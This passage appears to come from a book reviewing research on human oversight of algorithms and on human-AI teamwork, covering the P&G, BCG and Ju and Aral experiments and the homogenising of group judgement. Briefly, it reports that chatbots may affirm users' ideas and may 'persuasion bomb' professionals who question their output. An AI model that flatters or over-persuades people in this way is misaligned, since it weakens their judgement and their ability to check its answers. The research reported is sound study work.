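In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He argues that requiring it can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is easy to blame, even though others chose the system and set the workload.

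Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the case. The bail study supports his doubts about reviewers' abilities. The savings bank experiment shows that a person's involvement can raise trust without improving accuracy, though the bank's customers were better off for that involvement.

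Others accept much of this diagnosis but would try to fix human oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), proposes that institutions expect overseers to fail and build in safeguards, as democracies do with officials. Spatola would have agencies test whether staff can still detect errors after using a system for a long time, and monitor overreliance once the system is in use. These proposals have much in common with Green's, since all of them would test human reviewers rather than assume they are reliable.

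Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. The employee on protected leave needs someone who will listen to a fact missing from the data and can act on it, even if statistics show that the average override is harmful. But a right to appeal to a well-informed person could meet that need without requiring someone to approve every decision, which people do badly.

Green's concern about blame is harder to address with a better interface. If a careful check takes ten minutes and a bank allows two, a loan officer can fairly be held responsible for how she used the two minutes, including whether she ignored an obvious warning, but not for every error she missed. The executive who set the limit should answer for the errors it made likely. Naming an owner for each decision, as One New Zealand does, helps only if that person can change the workload, limit the AI's authority or withdraw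 the AI from use.

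## What field experiments in companies show about mixed teams

In studies of overrides, one person decides whether to accept one recommendation. But people in companies often work together to create something new, such as a product idea or an advertisement. This work rarely has a correct answer, so researchers compare its quality, speed and variety.

What a company study can show depends on its design. If researchers randomly assign staff to work with or without AI, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. In a before-and-after comparison, like the one He and colleagues made of developers' output, other changes can look like effects of AI. Interviews can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but not how common they are. Surveys record what people believe or are willing to report.

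### Procter & Gamble's product workshop

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G). Dell'Acqua also ran the recruiter experiment described earlier.

Between May and July 2024, P&G employees from commercial roles and research and development (R&D) joined a one-day online workshop. They worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or oral care. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI chatbot built on GPT-4. Every pair had one commercial and one R&D employee, the mix P&G normally uses in early product development. Those with the chatbot received an hour's training before they started, so the results reflect the training as well as the tool.

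Each person or pair wrote five ideas, picked one and developed it into a full proposal. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how each one had been produced.

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality compared with working alone without AI (standard deviations) | – | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
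| Proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |

A person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. AI raised the quality scores of people working alone by roughly 9.6%. Pairs also scored higher with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Dell’Acqua and colleagues emphasise that pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Their main comparison is with one person working without AI, though, and a company could also have two people work separately with AI. If each had a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would do so is

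1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%,

almost the same as the pair's 15.0%. These estimates are imprecise, and someone would still have to recognise the better proposal. But the experiment doesn't show that two people with AI achieve more together than apart.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that individuals with AI spent 16.4% less time on the task than people working alone without AI, and pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. This result does not appear in the published article. Even if it holds, the proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, so the extra time managers spend reading them may offset some of the time saved.

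The length of the proposals could also have impressed the experts. Among people without AI, longer proposals didn't score higher, but this is weak evidence about texts more than twice as long. The scores for the five initial ideas are stronger evidence. AI had already improved those, so the gain probably came from more than polish.

### Technical and commercial ideas

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Without AI, R&D employees working alone leaned towards technical solutions and commercial employees towards market-focused ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce clearly technical or clearly commercial proposals, perhaps because one member dominated, while pairs with AI produced more proposals in between.

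AI also helped employees who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with AI, they did about as well as pairs without AI that included someone with more experience of such work.

Using a chatbot to help R&D employees write balanced proposals could be useful when a company has trouble bringing R&D and commercial specialists together, which P&G's executives described as a real problem. But an employee who does this hasn't gained a commercial colleague's judgement. The commercial half may come largely from the AI, and the employee may struggle to tell whether it is right. The experts' scores don't establish whether it was right, because nobody observed whether the proposals succeeded as products.

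### What the workshop showed about judgement

The experiment did not measure independent judgement. Participants with AI didn't have to record their own view before using it, the researchers planted no errors, and a product idea has no correct answer. The results therefore can't show how often people accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones.

The final texts give some indication of how much people relied on the AI. The researchers counted a sentence as the AI's if it was at least 90% similar to something the chatbot had written, excluding sentences from people's own prompts. AI text made up more than three quarters of many participants' proposals, while some participants kept none. These figures measure copying better than overreliance, because people may have carefully checked the sentences they kept.

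People's choice of one of their five ideas comes closer to measuring judgement. Pairs without AI chose the idea that experts scored highest about 50% of the time. With AI, both individuals and pairs did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Those with AI still ended up with better ideas on average, because the AI had improved all five.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a chatbot tends to affirm ideas where a colleague might object, and that people may understand ideas less deeply when an AI helped develop them. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and participants may not have used the AI to choose. Participants with AI were also 9 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, which makes it less likely that flattery had simply made them overconfident. Shaw and Nave found the opposite effect with puzzles, where access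 to a chatbot raised confidence.

People who worked with AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration. The researchers caution that feeling better isn't always good for creative work, since some disagreement can lead people to explore further. A team that enjoys its work more may also have fewer of the arguments that expose weak ideas.

The participants were mostly strangers who worked together online for one day, so the results may not apply to established teams. P&G gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and four authors worked for the company. Random assignment and blind scoring make it unlikely that these ties distorted the scores, though they could have affected which results the paper emphasises.

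### An older warning from consulting

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on GPT-4 use with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The results first appeared in September 2023 and reached a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

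When tasks were within the AI's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of them, worked about 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. On a task beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to give a correct answer than consultants without AI. The "jagged frontier" in the title refers to this uneven effect across tasks.

Newer models can do much that GPT-4 couldn't, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks AI gets wrong now. It is still important because the task beyond the AI's abilities had a correct answer, unlike P&G's product problems. The tool made skilled professionals much better at some work but worse at other work, and a company that measured only the tasks where AI helped would have missed the harm.

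Questioning the AI may not have protected the consultants. A later working paper by Randazzo and colleagues, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, concludes that professionals get "persuasion bombed" when they try to validate a language model's output. The paper appears to be the Harvard research described earlier on how a model's replies change when users challenge it. A consultant who asks the AI to justify an answer may therefore become more convinced without any new evidence.

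### Making advertisements with an AI agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), researchers randomly paired 2,234 online participants with either another person or an AI agent, again based on an OpenAI model from 2024. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. Unlike P&G's chatbot, which answered questions, the agent could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images. Only people could submit an advertisement, so they kept formal authority.

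The experiment was randomised, but its participants were recruited from an online platform and were not employees. They were told only afterwards whether their partner was an AI, although about 95% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly.

People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner. The companion paper, *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), reports that 1,258 people with AI partners made 7,266 advertisements, or about 5.8 each. The 50% difference implies about 3.9 for each person with a human partner, or 7.7 per pair. A human pair therefore made more than one person with an AI, but fewer than the roughly 11.6 that two people, each with their own AI, would have made. The experiment had no group of people working alone without AI, so part of the advantage could come from not having to coordinate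 with another person.

Separate groups of people rated the advertisements. In those made with AI, the text scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images scored 0.14 points lower. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Overall, advertisements made with AI and those made by two people didn't differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long readers viewed the report.

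The researchers nevertheless argue that AI increased clicks by improving the text. Each extra point of text quality was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher, so AI's advantage in text would raise the rate by roughly 1%. At the average click rate of 0.14%, that is about 15 more clicks per million appearances. This effect is tiny, and the estimate relies on a correlation, since nobody randomly varied text quality.

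People with AI partners sent 56% more messages than people in human pairs but made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Their partners wrote 58% of the text, compared with 50% in human pairs. Among people with AI, those who handed over more of the writing got better text. Those whose messages focused on the task also made better advertisements, including better images. Ju and Aral present this as a way to overcome the AI's weaknesses. But participants chose how to communicate, so the more capable ones may have written clearer instructions. A separate experiment would need to test whether training staff to communicate this way improves their work.

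### When everyone consults the same AI

AI can improve each person's work and still harm the group. Asking several people is useful partly because they make different mistakes. If they all follow the same AI, they will make the same mistakes.

The earlier example shows how this happens. Five people, each right in 80% of cases, decide by majority vote. They can consult an AI that is right in 85% of cases, and all errors are unrelated. In the table, each person sometimes adopts the AI's answer unchecked and otherwise judges alone.

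| | Nobody uses the AI | Each adopts its answer 30% of the time | Each adopts its answer 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is right | 80% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| The majority is right | 94.2% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| At least four of the five are wrong together | 0.7% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

As people copy the AI more, each person becomes more accurate but the group becomes less accurate. A manager who assessed people one at a time would see only the improvement. The bottom row may matter most in practice, because four colleagues who agree seem to confirm one another even when they have mostly copied the same AI.

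The example exaggerates the loss. Colleagues' errors are usually related even without AI, so a group has less variety to lose.

In creative work, the loss is that people's ideas become more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, say in their title that generative AI "enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content". Both newer experiments found signs of the same pattern.

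Ju and Aral measured it with software that turns each advertisement's text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* is the list for one advertisement and *m* the average for all advertisements made in the same way (with AI or by two people), the distance between them is

*d* = 1 − (*u* · *m*) / (|*u*| |*m*|).

A distance of zero means the text points in the same direction as the average. Advertisements made with AI were 0.094 closer to their average than those made by two people, a significant difference. Among people with AI partners, those who delegated more of the writing produced less varied text, though this is again a correlation.

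At P&G, the proposals written with AI were also more similar in meaning. This finding appears only in an endnote to the article. The main text's argument that AI doesn't make ideas more uniform is based on the gap in quality between a participant's best and worst ideas, which stayed about the same. Both results can be true, because two employees could each have one excellent idea and four weaker ones, yet have the same five ideas. A company looking for one good product might not mind, but one that wants many different options would get duplicates.

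Neither experiment measured whether the resemblance harmed later decisions. The advertisements made with AI were more alike but performed as well on X, where each one competed for attention separately. Variety matters more when a company has to choose among the results, or when they could all share the same mistaken assumption.

### Writing separate views first

A group can preserve its range of views by collecting them before anyone uses AI or talks to the others. Each member reads the material and writes down an answer with the main reason for it. Once everyone's answers are in, the group sees them alongside the AI's. The discussion starts where members disagree with one another or with the AI, and the group keeps the original answers so that it can later check who was right.

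In the example, the majority of five separate answers is right in 94.2% of cases. The five split three to two in about a quarter of cases, and the majority is then right only 80% of the time. Following the AI in those split cases would raise the group's overall accuracy to 95.5%. The AI's answer is most useful when people are divided, and it does the least damage when they see it after committing to their own views.

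Ju and Aral suggest something similar for creative work, in which people brainstorm without the AI before it helps carry out their ideas. Neither their experiment nor the one at P&G tested this. The closest evidence is the research described earlier on judge-first workflows and hybrid confirmation trees, but that research did not involve teams whose members had to talk to each other.

Discussion could improve the outcome if colleagues notice that only one of them had spotted a problem, or worsen it if they give in as soon as the AI's output matches the most senior person's view. Members might also consult a chatbot before writing their supposedly separate views. That is hard to prevent when people work from home, though asking for notes on specific documents would make it less tempting.

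Having people form their own views before a discussion also takes time. If five people spend 15 minutes each, the company pays for 75 minutes of work. This makes sense for choosing a product to launch, but not for wording a routine email.

A company could test the method without much difficulty by giving similar problems to 40 teams and having the members of 20 randomly chosen teams write down their own views first. Experts who didn't know which teams had done this would score the results, and software could measure how similar the results were. Some problems should have known answers, including a few that the AI gets wrong. Otherwise the company would learn whether the ideas were good and varied, but not whether people had become better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

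### Why surveys can't settle the question

Some warnings about AI and managers' judgement come from theory. Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, describes a paper led by Dirk Lindebaum, a professor of management at the University of Bath. The paper uses the term "epistemic deskilling" for a gradual loss of decision-making ability when people hand too much thinking to AI, especially under time pressure. Lindebaum gives the example of a manager who asks a chatbot how to solve a problem instead of talking to the people involved. Over time, the manager gets less of the first-hand experience needed to recognise a bad answer.

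The paper also suggests that managers think more carefully when they know they will be accountable for a decision. That fits the flight experiment described earlier, but the effect still needs to be measured in managers. Dunham supports the claim with the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey, whose correlations can't show that AI caused anyone to lose a skill.

Consultancies' surveys of managers have the same weakness. A survey might find that companies that redesigned their work around AI report better returns more often than companies that didn't. The redesign may have helped, but well-run companies may also be more likely both to redesign work and to make money from AI.

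Suppose a hypothetical group contains 100 well-run companies and 100 badly run ones. Half of the well-run companies and a tenth of the badly run ones profit from AI, whether or not they redesign their work. If 60 of the well-run companies and 20 of the badly run ones redesign their work, 40% of the redesigners will profit, compared with 23% of the rest. Redesign has no effect here, but it appears to bring a large benefit because well-run companies are more likely both to redesign and to profit.

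The returns could also have led to the redesign, because a company that has already earned money from AI can afford to reorganise. Often the same manager reports both the redesign and the returns, and one who led an expensive reorganisation has a reason to call it a success. A consultancy that sells such reorganisations also benefits from the finding. A company with many similar departments could get better evidence by randomly choosing which to redesign first, then comparing their results with those of the departments still waiting.
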